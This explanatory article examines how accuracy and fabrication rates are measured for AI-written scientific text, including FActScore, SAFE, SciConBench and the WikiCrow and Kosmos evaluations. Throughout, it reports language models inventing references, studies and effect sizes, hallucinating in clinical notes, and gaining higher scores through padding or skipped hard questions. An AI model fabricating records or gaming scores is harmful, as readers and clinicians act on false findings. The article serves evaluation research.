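# Average accuracy and fabricated claims in AI-generated scientific text

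## What an accuracy figure for generated scientific text averages

AI-generated scientific text is writing on scientific subjects produced wholly or mostly by a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it. WikiCrow, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, writes encyclopedia-style articles that each summarise what researchers know about a human gene. Literature reviews, often sold as "deep research" reports, draw on many papers to answer a question. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses data. It takes a dataset and an objective, runs for up to twelve hours and produces reports of its findings. Other systems write complete papers, with experiments, tables and figures.

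Evaluations of AI-generated scientific text tend to report a single accuracy percentage. For example, in *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists grade 102 statements from three of the system's reports and reported that 79.4% were accurate. That figure is an average, so its meaning depends on what the evaluators averaged.

### Why evaluators grade a sample

Checking generated text is slow and costs money. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers $4 per text to compare AI-written biographies of roughly 110 to 155 words with Wikipedia, one assertion at a time. These texts were easy to check because the freelancers needed only one website.

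Scientific reports are much harder to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot for their benchmark and found that one report can hold hundreds of checkable statements and that a single difficult statement can take hours to settle. They then recruited doctoral students to check reports in their own specialities. The students graded only about 40 statements per report, which the researchers picked for importance and risk. The test set has 621 statements from 15 reports and took more than 400 hours of expert time to produce, over several rounds of review.

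Software reduces the work of checking claims but doesn't eliminate it. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), verifying scientific text takes a lot of effort for AI systems as well as for people, partly because the evidence for a claim may be scattered across a long paper. The volume of text also keeps growing. In *grokipedia*, their coverage of Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia for the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Moody quote an analysis that found 5.9 million pages in the site map. At fifty claims a page, that would be close to 300 million claims, on science and everything else. So evaluators draw a sample, grade it and report the share that passed.

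### Claims, errors and fabrications

A claim is an assertion that someone can check on its own, such as a finding or a reported number. For example, "The trial enrolled 204 patients and the drug lowered their blood pressure" contains two claims. A record is any item that someone can check on its own, including claims, references and data values. Claim-level accuracy is the share of checked claims that graders judge correct.

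When graders mark a claim "correct", they have usually established that the cited source or data support it, not that it matches the facts. A supported claim can still be false if its source is outdated or disputed, and Huang and colleagues criticise citation checks for confusing the backing of one text with the consensus of a field. Accurate claims can also be graded as unsupported. When Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) graded WikiCrow's statements in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, their "cited and unsupported" category included accurate statements with the wrong citation.

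Huang and colleagues label claims that are neither shown to be true nor refuted as inconclusive, then group them with contradicted claims when they score a checker. If a text scores 98%, the other 2% may therefore be a mixture of refuted claims, unproven claims and true claims with a bad citation. Evaluators also differ in what they check against. Min and colleagues count a claim as supported if it is backed by a source the evaluator chooses, in their case Wikipedia, while Mitchener and colleagues accepted a statement if an expert could reproduce it or find support for it in the literature.

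A fabricated record, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper or a result that no experiment produced, describes something that does not exist or never happened. The term implies nothing about intent. A review that gives a trial's enrolment as 240 when the trial's own report gives 204 contains an ordinary error, which a reader can correct by checking the report. But if the review describes a trial of 240 patients that nobody ever ran, the trial is fabricated and there is no correct figure to restore.

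*HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of language model mistakes, similarly distinguishes text that contradicts established knowledge from unverifiable information with no basis in the world.

A fabricated claim can still be true. A generated paper may report an experiment that nobody ran and give a result that a real experiment would have confirmed. A grader who checks only whether the result is true will mark it as accurate.

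In the few places where someone has counted, fabrication accounts for less of what goes wrong than one might expect. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI research agents, using the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The rest had no source there. This is one benchmark and a small sample, so the ratio may not carry over to other systems.

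A journalist's check of his own Grokipedia entry had a similar result. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found 32 errors in the 5,600-word article and judged only seven of them to be inventions, including an award he never won. A separate article credited him with another Bill Adair's long career in minor league baseball.

It can be hard to distinguish a fabricated citation from a real one with errors. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a reference to Self-Refine, a well-known machine-learning paper, that had the correct identifier but an invented author list and an altered title. İlter counted it as fabricated because no publication matches that description, and counted references to real works as metadata errors when they had nothing worse than a faulty identifier.

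*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, counts any mismatch between a paper and its code or results as fabrication, which is a broader definition than Alfaqeeh and colleagues use. One of its examples is a paper that reports a difference of about 10 percentage points when its results file shows 2.2. Under Alfaqeeh and colleagues' definition, the 10 would count as invented only if it had not come from some other run. Fabrication rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define fabrication the same way.

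### Three different figures

Suppose an evaluator has checked *N* articles in full. Article *i* contains *n*ᵢ claims, of which *c*ᵢ are correct. The average over all claims pools everything:

(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_N) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*_N)

The average of article scores grades each article first and then gives every article the same weight:

(*c*₁/*n*₁ + *c*₂/*n*₂ + … + *c*_N/*n*_N) / *N*

Pooled accuracy and the average of article scores are equal when all articles have the same number of claims, but can differ a lot otherwise. If one article has 90 claims, all correct, and another has 10 claims, five of them false, pooling gives 95 correct out of 100, or 95%. The article scores are 100% and 50%, which average to 75%. The pooled figure suits someone who cares about the whole body of text, and the average of article scores suits someone who will open one article at random. Mitchener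 and colleagues pooled statements from three reports, while Min and colleagues averaged over biographies, leaving out the cases where the model declined to write one.

A different measure is the share of articles free of fabrication, which is the number of articles with no fabricated record divided by *N*. The remaining share is the article-level fabrication rate. An article with even one invented reference counts toward this rate, however accurate the rest of it is. Fortune (2026) reported such a rate for biomedical papers, finding that one in 277 had at least one non-existent reference in the first seven weeks of 2026.

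The share of papers containing a fabricated claim can be much higher than the share of claims that are fabricated. Across five sources of AI-written papers, Chen and colleagues found that 0.4% to 53.6% of claims were fabricated under their broad definition, while 10.0% to 81.5% of papers contained at least one such claim.

### Two sets of articles with the same score

Consider two hypothetical sets of 100 articles, with 50 claims per article and 5,000 per set. In the scattered set, every article has exactly one false claim. In the concentrated set, two articles are entirely invented and the other 98 have no false claims. Each set has 100 false claims.

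| | Scattered set | Concentrated set |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all claims | 98% | 98% |
| Average of article scores | 98% | 98% |
| Articles with no false claim | 0 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Lowest article score | 98% | 0% |
| Other false claims in an article where a reader has found one | 0 | 49 |

The two sets have the same average accuracy but differ in every row below it in the table. A reader who finds a mistake in an article from the scattered set can correct it and trust the other 49 claims, but a mistake in the concentrated set means the whole article is worthless. Checking a single claim is enough to expose an invented article, whereas a reader who checks ten of the fifty claims in a scattered article will miss the false one four times out of five.

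The example doesn't specify what kind of false claims the scattered set contains. If they are all slips, such as misread numbers, the article-level fabrication rate is zero. If they are all invented findings, the rate is 100%. The concentrated set has a rate of 2%. An accuracy of 98% is therefore compatible with any article-level fabrication rate from 0% to 100%, even when the number and length of the articles are fixed.

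Which pattern is worse depends on how the articles are used. Someone who takes a single number from a random article has a 2% chance of picking a false one in either set. Someone whose argument needs all fifty claims in an article to be true will always fail with the scattered set, but only one time in fifty with the concentrated set. The scattered set may be less bad for an editor who fears that a wholly fictitious study will enter the literature, at least if its false claims are slips.

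Real data can come close to the concentrated pattern. İlter examined the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and identified 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The papers were ordinary preprints, not the output of one AI system. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers, and 46 papers had none, so the 0.14% rate is a poor description of nearly every individual paper, although it fairly describes the whole collection.

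Two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured this outside scientific writing by comparing language models with versions compressed to reduce running costs. Accuracy was identical in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 some answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, about a third of the answers switched, with 17.17% going from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right. An exact tie is more likely to occur by chance on such a small test, so this case shows what is possible, not what is typical.

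### What the average is good for

The average is still the right statistic for comparing systems on the same task. To compare WikiCrow with Wikipedia, Skarlinski and colleagues mixed statements from both, hid their origin from the graders, and found that 83.0% of WikiCrow's statements were cited and supported, against 61.5% of Wikipedia's. Any strictness or leniency in the grading applied to both sources. Min and colleagues used an automated version of their score to rank 13 language models on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

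An average is also useful for tracking progress between versions of one system, if the task and the grading stay the same. A publisher can use it to estimate how many claims will need correcting. At 98% accuracy, about 100 of 5,000 claims will be false, however the errors are distributed.

Even for these purposes, the average is more useful when published with the results behind it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which deals with AI agents, warns that the mean can rise even when a newer version of an agent does worse on some tasks, and recommends publishing results for individual tasks as well.

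Readers can't learn from the average whether to rely on a particular sentence, which is what most of them want to know. A 2% chance of error is the right estimate for someone who knows only that the sentence came from the set. But readers also know its subject, which matters a great deal. In the biographies that Min and colleagues graded, the version of ChatGPT tested was 58% accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 16% as the people described became more obscure. The overall score was a sound summary of the model but far too high an estimate for a reader looking up a little-known person. Accuracy was also lower for claims that came later in a text.

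Someone reading about an obscure person learns more from an accuracy score for obscure people than from a score for everybody, but the narrower score still averages over many sentences, some true and some false. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmark scores in general. A score summarises behaviour on selected tasks, whereas reliability is the probability of service without failure in future use, under stated conditions and for particular users. Zhao accepts that a score can be evidence of reliability when the sample matches the intended use. That match is never close enough to establish whether one sentence in an article is true, so the reader has to check the source or data behind it.

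## How an article is divided into claims and scored

Most automatic grading of generated text follows FActScore, a procedure that Min and colleagues published in 2023. Software divides a text into small claims, looks for evidence on each one and reports the share that the evidence supports. Researchers call these claims atomic facts, even when they are false. Later systems carry out the same steps in different ways, which can change the same text's score by tens of percentage points.

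### Splitting the text

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a version of the procedure for medicine. Its 9,214 questions come from Cochrane reviews, in which experts weigh the available studies on a medical question and write a short conclusion. An AI system searches the web and writes its own conclusion, which software then compares with the review.

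The software first splits the conclusion into sentences and removes filler such as "Happy to help". A language model then divides each sentence into claims and rewrites every claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, it replaces "this method" with the method's name, and if a claim says that a drug works "better", it adds what the drug is being compared with. A smaller model then removes claims that are irrelevant to the question or repeat another claim from the same sentence.

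The rewriting matters because a fragment may be impossible to check. For example, *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) includes an AI-written answer with the words "They identified 215,077 live births", which nobody can look up without knowing who "they" were.

Splitting a text into claims can also change its meaning. Doctors compared 469 of SciConBench's extracted claims with the original sentences and judged 96.4% faithful. In one of the failures, the original said that some studies had noted less chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin, but the extracted claim stated a broader association. Another claim mentioned a possible lymphoma risk but left out the numbers for its size and uncertainty. If a checker marks an altered claim as wrong, the text loses a point because of a splitting error.

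### Evidence, verdict and average

Min and colleagues' software searches Wikipedia for passages related to a claim, then gives the passages and the claim to a language model, which judges whether the claim is true or false. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, searches Google instead. SAFE uses GPT-3.5 to evaluate the text, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark. Searching Google covers more subjects but brings in weaker evidence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which SAFE sent five queries about one claim, got back repetitive snippets and wrongly concluded that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

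DAHL applies the method to biomedicine. Seo and colleagues had GPT-4 write exam questions from 2,519 research papers and kept 8,573 that made sense without the paper. GPT-4o splits each model's answers into claims, and a model from the search company Perplexity, which draws on online documents, labels each claim true or false. Seo and colleagues tested eight model families in 2024, of which GPT-4o scored highest (93.65%) and MPT lowest (73.55%). To check the splitting, they compared the number of claims that GPT-4o and a human annotator found in 99 samples. The counts didn't differ significantly, but GPT-4o and the annotator may have identified different claims.

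SciConBench gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is supported if the Cochrane review states or clearly implies it, contradicted if it conflicts with the review, and not supported if the review doesn't settle it. The judge is a language model, which makes mistakes but takes about two seconds per claim, compared with about six minutes for doctors. In the main evaluation, extracting the claims cost $1,239 and judging them cost $527.

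The last step is the average. If a text has *n* claims and the source supports *S* of them, its score is

*f* = *S* / *n*

FActScore is the mean of *f* over a model's texts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, describes the same measure as supported claims divided by all generated claims. Taken literally, this is the pooled figure rather than the mean of the article scores.

A few evaluators also publish the share of texts in which every claim has support. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a list of claims and asked them to write a text without adding anything. On two tasks where the models could leave claims out, at most 70% of any model's texts contained only claims from the list.

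### The size of the unit

Min and colleagues chose small claims because a sentence often contains several. Sentences in ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 claims, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A grader who scores whole sentences has to either mark a mixed sentence as unsupported or add a category for partial support, and graders tend to disagree about what belongs in that category.

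The choice of unit greatly affects the score. Suppose an article has 60 claims in 20 sentences, grouped into 8 passages, and 3 of the claims are false. A sentence or passage counts as correct only if every claim in it is correct.

| Unit | Number of units | Score if the false claims are in three different passages | Score if they are all in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 60 | 95% | 95% |
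| Sentence | 20 | 85% | 95% |
| Passage | 8 | 62.5% | 87.5% |

With the false claims in three passages, the same article scores 95%, 85% or 62.5%, depending on the unit scored. The score by claim doesn't depend on where the false claims are. The other two scores also depend on how close together the false claims are, so neither can be converted into a score by claim without that information. This makes it risky to compare a figure for claims with one for passages, the unit WikiCrow's graders used.

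When an article is scored by sentence, the score also depends on how many claims each sentence contains. In SciConBench, conclusions by o4-mini-deep-research averaged about 2.7 claims per sentence, and those by GPT-5.1 without web access averaged about 5.6. If 5% of each model's claims were false and the errors were independent, 87% of o4-mini-deep-research's sentences would be free of error (0.95^2.7), compared with 75% of GPT-5.1's (0.95^5.6).

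Scoring by claim still leaves open how finely to split a sentence. The earlier example, "The trial enrolled 204 patients and the drug lowered their blood pressure", counts as two claims, but a finer splitter might produce five: there was a trial, it enrolled patients, there were 204 of them, they took a drug, and the drug lowered their blood pressure. If only the number is wrong, the sentence scores 50% with the coarse split and 80% with the fine one. If the trial never took place, the sentence scores zero with both. Finer splitting therefore reduces the effect of a small error on the sentence's score, but not the effect of an invented study. An invented study also lowers the article's score more when it is described in detail than when it is mentioned once.

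He and colleagues argue for a unit between the sentence and the atomic fact, because very small claims often lack the context a checker needs. Their units are short statements that each describe one event or state and make sense alone. This seems a sensible compromise for scientific text, where a finding may hold only for a certain dose or group of patients. The splitter must still decide how much context to include in each claim.

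### Padding and coverage

Adding 40 trivial true claims, such as that the heart pumps blood, to the 60-claim article would raise its score from 95% to 97%. The article would still contain the same three false claims, and a reader who relies on them would be no better off.

A percentage alone is also a poor guide to how many false claims a text contains. Min and colleagues estimated that two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, each had about 40% of their claims supported. But Alpaca wrote about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so Alpaca made roughly 10 unsupported claims per biography and Vicuna 27. A model can also score 100% by writing only one safe sentence.

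SAFE's creators dealt with very short answers by adding a measure of length. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in a response and *N* the number of unsupported ones, leaving out irrelevant claims. The evaluator chooses *K*, the number of supported claims that a reader would want. Then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall at *K* = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

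If *S* is zero, so is F1@*K*. F1@*K* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. *HalluLens* reports results for two values of *K*, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with *K* at 64 but 66.4 with *K* at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. At that precision, a response with 39 supported claims would get about the same score.

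F1@*K* penalises short answers, but it rewards padding even more than plain accuracy does. At *K* = 178, the 60-claim article scores 48%, and the 40 trivial additions raise its score to 70%. At *K* = 64, they raise it from 92% to 98%. The usual test prompts also encourage padding. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of how to train models to be more factual, followed SAFE in asking in every prompt for as many details and examples as possible.

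SciConBench measures coverage against a list of things that the answer should contain. Its recall is the share of the claims in the Cochrane authors' conclusion that the AI-written conclusion also makes. Trivial claims can't raise this figure, and they lower precision if the review doesn't mention them. Precision has an extra penalty for contradictions:

precision = share of claims supported × (1 − share of claims contradicted)

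If a conclusion has 20 claims, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Each conclusion's final score is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the benchmark averages these scores over questions. Jung and colleagues found that longer conclusions tended to have higher recall and lower precision, so length alone did not produce a better score.

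Scores on SciConBench are low. In the September 2026 release, which tested seven recent models on 185 reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest at 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Software blocked the models from opening the Cochrane review they were being tested on. In the original evaluation, o3-deep-research had the best score under the same restriction, 0.337, and scored 0.508 without that restriction. That evaluation used a different set of 268 reviews, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress.

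When Jung and colleagues submitted the Cochrane authors' own conclusions for 100 of the reviews, these scored 0.95, so the low scores don't come from a flaw that would lower the score of any text. The conclusions were being compared with themselves and the reviews they came from, so this result tests the scoring and not human ability. It suggests that splitting an answer into claims and judging them takes little off the score of a correct answer. The method's drawback is that it needs an expert answer for comparison, which most generated articles don't have.

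### Unverifiable claims and refusals

SciConBench's judge marks each claim as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of what the model wrote is false. When o3-deep-research had no access to the reviews, the judge found 45.0% of its 8,006 claims supported, 6.3% contradicted and 48.7% neither. Its accuracy is 45% if only supported claims count as correct, 88% if the claims marked neither are left out, and 94% if every claim counts as correct unless the review contradicts it.

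None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting unverifiable claims as errors unfairly penalises true side remarks that the review had no reason to mention. But an invented result may also be absent from every source, so accepting unverifiable claims leaves much of the fabrication unpenalised. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of the models' work and found that some conclusions gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources the model had retrieved. For someone worried about fabrication, it is safer to count unverifiable claims as errors, or at least to report their share separately.

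Refusals and irrelevant claims can change a score too. FActScore ignores refusals but counts irrelevant claims as unsupported. The label shares that Min and colleagues published make it possible to estimate what other rules would have given:

| Rule | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and irrelevant claims count against the model | 50% | 65% |
| Refusals left out (FActScore) | 58% | 72% |
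| Refusals and irrelevant claims left out | about 65% | about 85% |

PerplexityAI, a search engine with a language model, gains most from the last rule because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 points to about 21. However, Min and colleagues also call a claim irrelevant if it depends on an earlier claim that is unsupported. If an article invents a study and then describes its methods and results, a grader who follows that definition and drops irrelevant claims could count the whole invention as a single error.

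Leaving out refusals is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much of what a model writes is true. Seo and colleagues also leave out answers such as "I don't know", which they regard as a matter of informativeness. However, a model that refuses the hard questions is then scored on easier ones. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score, which makes this visible. On SciConBench the effect is currently small. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on five of the 185 reviews, and counting those as zero would lower its score from 0.312 to about 0.304.

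### Support by a source and truth

Min and colleagues let the evaluator choose the source because sources can conflict and readers trust different ones. FActScore assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself and that nobody could reasonably dispute whether it supports a claim. They tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these come fairly close to meeting both conditions, and they warn that it doesn't suit nuanced or debatable claims.

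Two doctors who independently labelled claims for SciConBench gave the same precision verdict only 69% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from cautious wording. In one example from the recall task, the claim was that extra rehabilitation after a stroke "may provide" added benefits, and the comparison text said that higher doses generally gave better results at certain stages of recovery. One doctor thought this was enough support for the claim and the other did not.

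Missing information in the source is another problem. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that graders had marked as unsupported. In 23% of the cases, the grader had found no direct contradiction and had inferred the error because Wikipedia didn't mention the claim, for example one about an actor's donations to charity. That inference is fair for a famous film role but much weaker for a donation. In another 10%, the graders were wrong, typically because the information was on a different Wikipedia page.

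A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, a model has to write a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics, using supplied claims that fit this premise. A model that repeats the claims gets a perfect score, which is correct for a test of faithfulness to a given input. The same problem is less obvious when a literature review faithfully summarises a paper with fabricated data.

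### Equal weights and severity

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong middle initial costs as much as a wrong drug dose. The obvious alternative is to give claim *i* a weight *w*ᵢ according to its importance and compute

weighted accuracy = total weight of the correct claims / total weight of all claims

Suppose five of the 60 claims in the example are central findings with a weight of 10, and the other 55 have a weight of 1. If the three false claims are all minor, weighted accuracy is 97%. If all three are central findings, it is 71%. The unweighted score is 95% in both cases. Giving trivial claims a weight of zero would also remove the reward for padding an article with them. However, someone has to choose the weights, and the text provides no basis for deciding whether a central finding should count as much as ten minor claims or a hundred.

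Medical researchers often avoid this by sorting errors into grades and counting each grade separately. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did this for notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. They recruited 50 doctors to grade the notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

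A sentence with no basis in the transcript counted as a hallucination, and a clinically relevant statement missing from the note counted as an omission. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
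| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |

An ordinary accuracy score for these notes would be 98.5%, since it ignores omissions and counts all hallucinations equally. Grading errors by severity shows that about one sentence in 155 contained a major hallucination, meaning one that could affect a patient's care. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but only 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

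Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, a larger share than in the research-agent papers and the Grokipedia article. Another 56 were negations, most of which contradicted what the doctor or patient had said. Major hallucinations were most common in the treatment plan section of the note, where a colleague might act on them.

Severity grades don't always show which set-up is better. One of the two best set-ups had one major hallucination and ten major omissions over its 25 notes, and the other had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The second looks safer if major hallucinations and major omissions are equally dangerous, but someone who thinks doctors notice omissions more easily than hallucinations might prefer the first. Asgari and colleagues also rated the possible harm of major errors on a five-level scale adapted from medical device safety, which accounts for both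 the injury and the number of patients affected. Their results come from a single model and only 25 different consultations, so the rates may not hold for other models or consultations.

Other studies have found similar gaps between the number of errors and the number of serious ones. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, divided errors into major and minor in the same way. Ten of the 19 hallucinations were major, including five of the six fabrications, though these numbers are too small to show that fabrications are generally worse. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reviewers graded errors from 1 to 5 and found hallucinations in 11.5% of 356 draft notes, but only 2.5% of the notes had a hallucination in the two most serious grades.

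This kind of grading works in medicine because doctors can consider how an error would affect the patient. It is harder for a general scientific article, whose readers may use it for anything from a school essay to the design of a trial. A wrong sample size that is harmless in the essay might ruin the trial. A reasonable substitute is to grade each error by whether correcting it would change one of the article's main conclusions, and to publish the count for each grade with the overall score.

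## How the accuracy of WikiCrow and Kosmos was measured

Expert graders produced both WikiCrow's 83.0% and Kosmos's 79.4%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because WikiCrow's graders checked passages against their citations, while Kosmos's graders were told to ignore the citations. Edison Scientific, which runs Kosmos, is a commercial spinout of FutureHouse, which built WikiCrow.

### Sampling WikiCrow's articles

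In 2024, Skarlinski and colleagues compared WikiCrow with Wikipedia on genes that already had a full Wikipedia article. Of the 19,255 human genes that code for proteins, 3,639 had one, and the rest had a stub or nothing. The researchers drew 300 genes from the 3,639, then collected 500 Wikipedia statements by repeatedly picking a gene and a passage from its article. Some genes came up several times and others never did, so the statements covered only 240 genes. WikiCrow wrote an article on each of these, and the researchers paired every Wikipedia statement with a random WikiCrow statement about the same gene.

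Picking the gene first and then a passage from its article gives short and long articles equal weight. The resulting percentage is therefore closer to an average of article scores than to a percentage calculated from all statements pooled together.

This design leaves out the 15,616 genes without a full article, for which an automatic writer would be most useful. WikiCrow may be less accurate on them, as ChatGPT was on obscure people. WikiCrow's accuracy may not drop in the same way, because it looks up papers instead of relying on what a model learned in training, but the 2024 evaluation didn't test this.

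To hide the origin of the statements, the researchers removed the formatting, replaced the references with random numbers and shuffled the statements. Four outside experts each received 200 statements. They earned $10 for each one they graded, plus a bonus of $10 each if they graded more than 50 by a deadline. The researchers counted only statements graded in the order given, so that nobody could skip to the easy ones, which left 375 gradings.

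### Grading rules

A WikiCrow statement ended at a set of references or a paragraph break, so it could contain several sentences. The graders checked whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited literature supported it. One unsupported sentence made the whole statement fail, so longer statements were more likely to fail.

The same rule applied to Wikipedia, so it would distort the comparison only if one source's statements tended to be longer. Skarlinski and colleagues tried to split WikiCrow's text in a way that matched Wikipedia's structure. If Wikipedia's statements were still longer, their length would account for part of its higher failure rate.

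Background information passed without direct support if an undergraduate biology student would know it. A more specialised fact failed if the cited source didn't state it, even if the fact was true. A link to a database passed only if the page showed the fact without readers having to run a query and work out the answer themselves. In *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)" than human*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer judged these criteria looser than Wikipedia's own.

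### What the graders found

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements (inferred) | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Reasoning errors | 12 | 26 |
| Attribution errors | 10 | 16 |

The totals in the first row are inferred. They reproduce the published percentages and significance tests but leave 35 gradings unaccounted for, which probably include statements that graders marked as not applicable.

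Skarlinski and colleagues sorted the unsupported statements into types themselves. They counted a statement as a reasoning error if it contradicted its sources, went too far beyond them or had no support in any of them. They counted a statement as an attribution error if it was probably right but its citation was in the wrong place or too broad, such as a database's front page. WikiCrow had significantly fewer reasoning errors than Wikipedia, but the difference in attribution errors could easily be due to chance.

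WikiCrow's accuracy under these gradings depends on what is counted. It is 83.0% if a statement needs a supporting citation to count as correct, 86.1% if uncited statements are excluded, and 93% if only reasoning errors count against it. A developer could defend reporting any of the three as "accuracy", so readers need to know which one they are seeing.

The grading had no separate category for fabrications. A WikiCrow statement about an experiment that nobody had performed would be either among the 12 reasoning errors, which also include exaggerated readings of real papers, or among the roughly six statements without a citation. If the grading was right, at most about 18 of the 171 statements (11%) were fabricated, and possibly none were.

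More than one grader checked 40 of the statements, and the graders agreed on 31 of them, which Skarlinski and colleagues regarded as good agreement. But they disagreed on the other nine, or 22.5%, which is higher than the 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements that were cited but unsupported. Since the graders didn't know whether they were reading WikiCrow or Wikipedia, their inconsistency should have affected both about equally, so WikiCrow's lead over Wikipedia is more trustworthy than the percentage measured for either source.

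### The earlier figure of 9%

FutureHouse had published a lower error rate the year before. In *WikiCrow*, Rodriques (2023) announced draft articles on all 15,616 genes that lacked a full Wikipedia article. He estimated from a random sample of 100 statements that about 9% were incorrect, and he expected the error rate to fall as the system improved.

The next published error rate was 13.5%, up from 9% for the earlier articles, although the system had improved. Rodriques (2024) acknowledged in *PaperQA2* that the earlier articles were less accurate on average than Wikipedia's, while the new ones were more accurate than Wikipedia's.

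FutureHouse changed how it measured errors, which alone could explain the rise in the error rate. The 2023 evaluation used only single sentences with one source, whereas the 2024 statements could contain several sentences and several sources. If 9% of sentences are wrong and the errors are independent, about 13% of statements averaging one and a half sentences will contain an error.

Skarlinski and colleagues give two other reasons. The new study compared articles on the same genes, which removed the old sample's bias towards longer and better articles, and it used blinded outside graders. They note that the old method had produced lower rates of unsupported statements for both Wikipedia and WikiCrow, as one would expect if the older test was easier.

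### How experts graded Kosmos

Kosmos's reports include results of its own data analyses, which nobody could check by reading the literature. Mitchener and colleagues took their 102 statements from three reports that they call "representative" and sorted them into data analysis results, statements from the literature, and syntheses, which interpret the other two. An average report contains three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, so the sample probably covered between a third and a half of the claims in the three reports.

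With only three reports, the choice of reports greatly affects the overall accuracy. If each supplied 34 statements, replacing a report that was 80% accurate with one that was 50% accurate would lower the overall accuracy by 10 percentage points.

The graders applied a different test to each type of statement:

| Type | What the grader did | When the statement passed |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same dataset independently | The central idea held, even if the exact numbers differed |
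| Literature | Searched for papers on the subject | The literature supported it and no part was obviously wrong |
| Synthesis | Read the report and a summary of the context, assuming the summary was correct | It was a reasonable inference |

Graders could not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited for a statement. This made the check more demanding in one way, because they had to reach the result independently. But a true statement with an irrelevant or invented reference would pass, whereas it would have failed in the WikiCrow evaluation. Kosmos's 79.4% therefore does not measure how often its references are wrong or fabricated.

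Graders could also answer "unsure". The developers reviewed those answers and, if a statement was malformed or lacked information, clarified the statement and asked for a definite verdict. People reading a Kosmos report don't get these clarifications, so the published accuracy may be somewhat higher than what they would find.

Mitchener and colleagues describe the graders as independent scientists and also credit ten of the paper's authors, including one Edison employee, with scientific evaluation of Kosmos's output. That credit may refer to a separate exercise, in which academic groups rated the novelty of the findings and estimated how much time Kosmos had saved them.

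### One average over three types of statement

Mitchener and colleagues published an accuracy figure for each type. The counts below are inferences, chosen to add up to 102 and match all four percentages.

| Type | Accuracy | Inferred count | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 54% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 27% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 19% |
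| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 100% |

The overall figure is a weighted average. If *w* is a type's share of the sample and *a* is its accuracy, then

overall accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃

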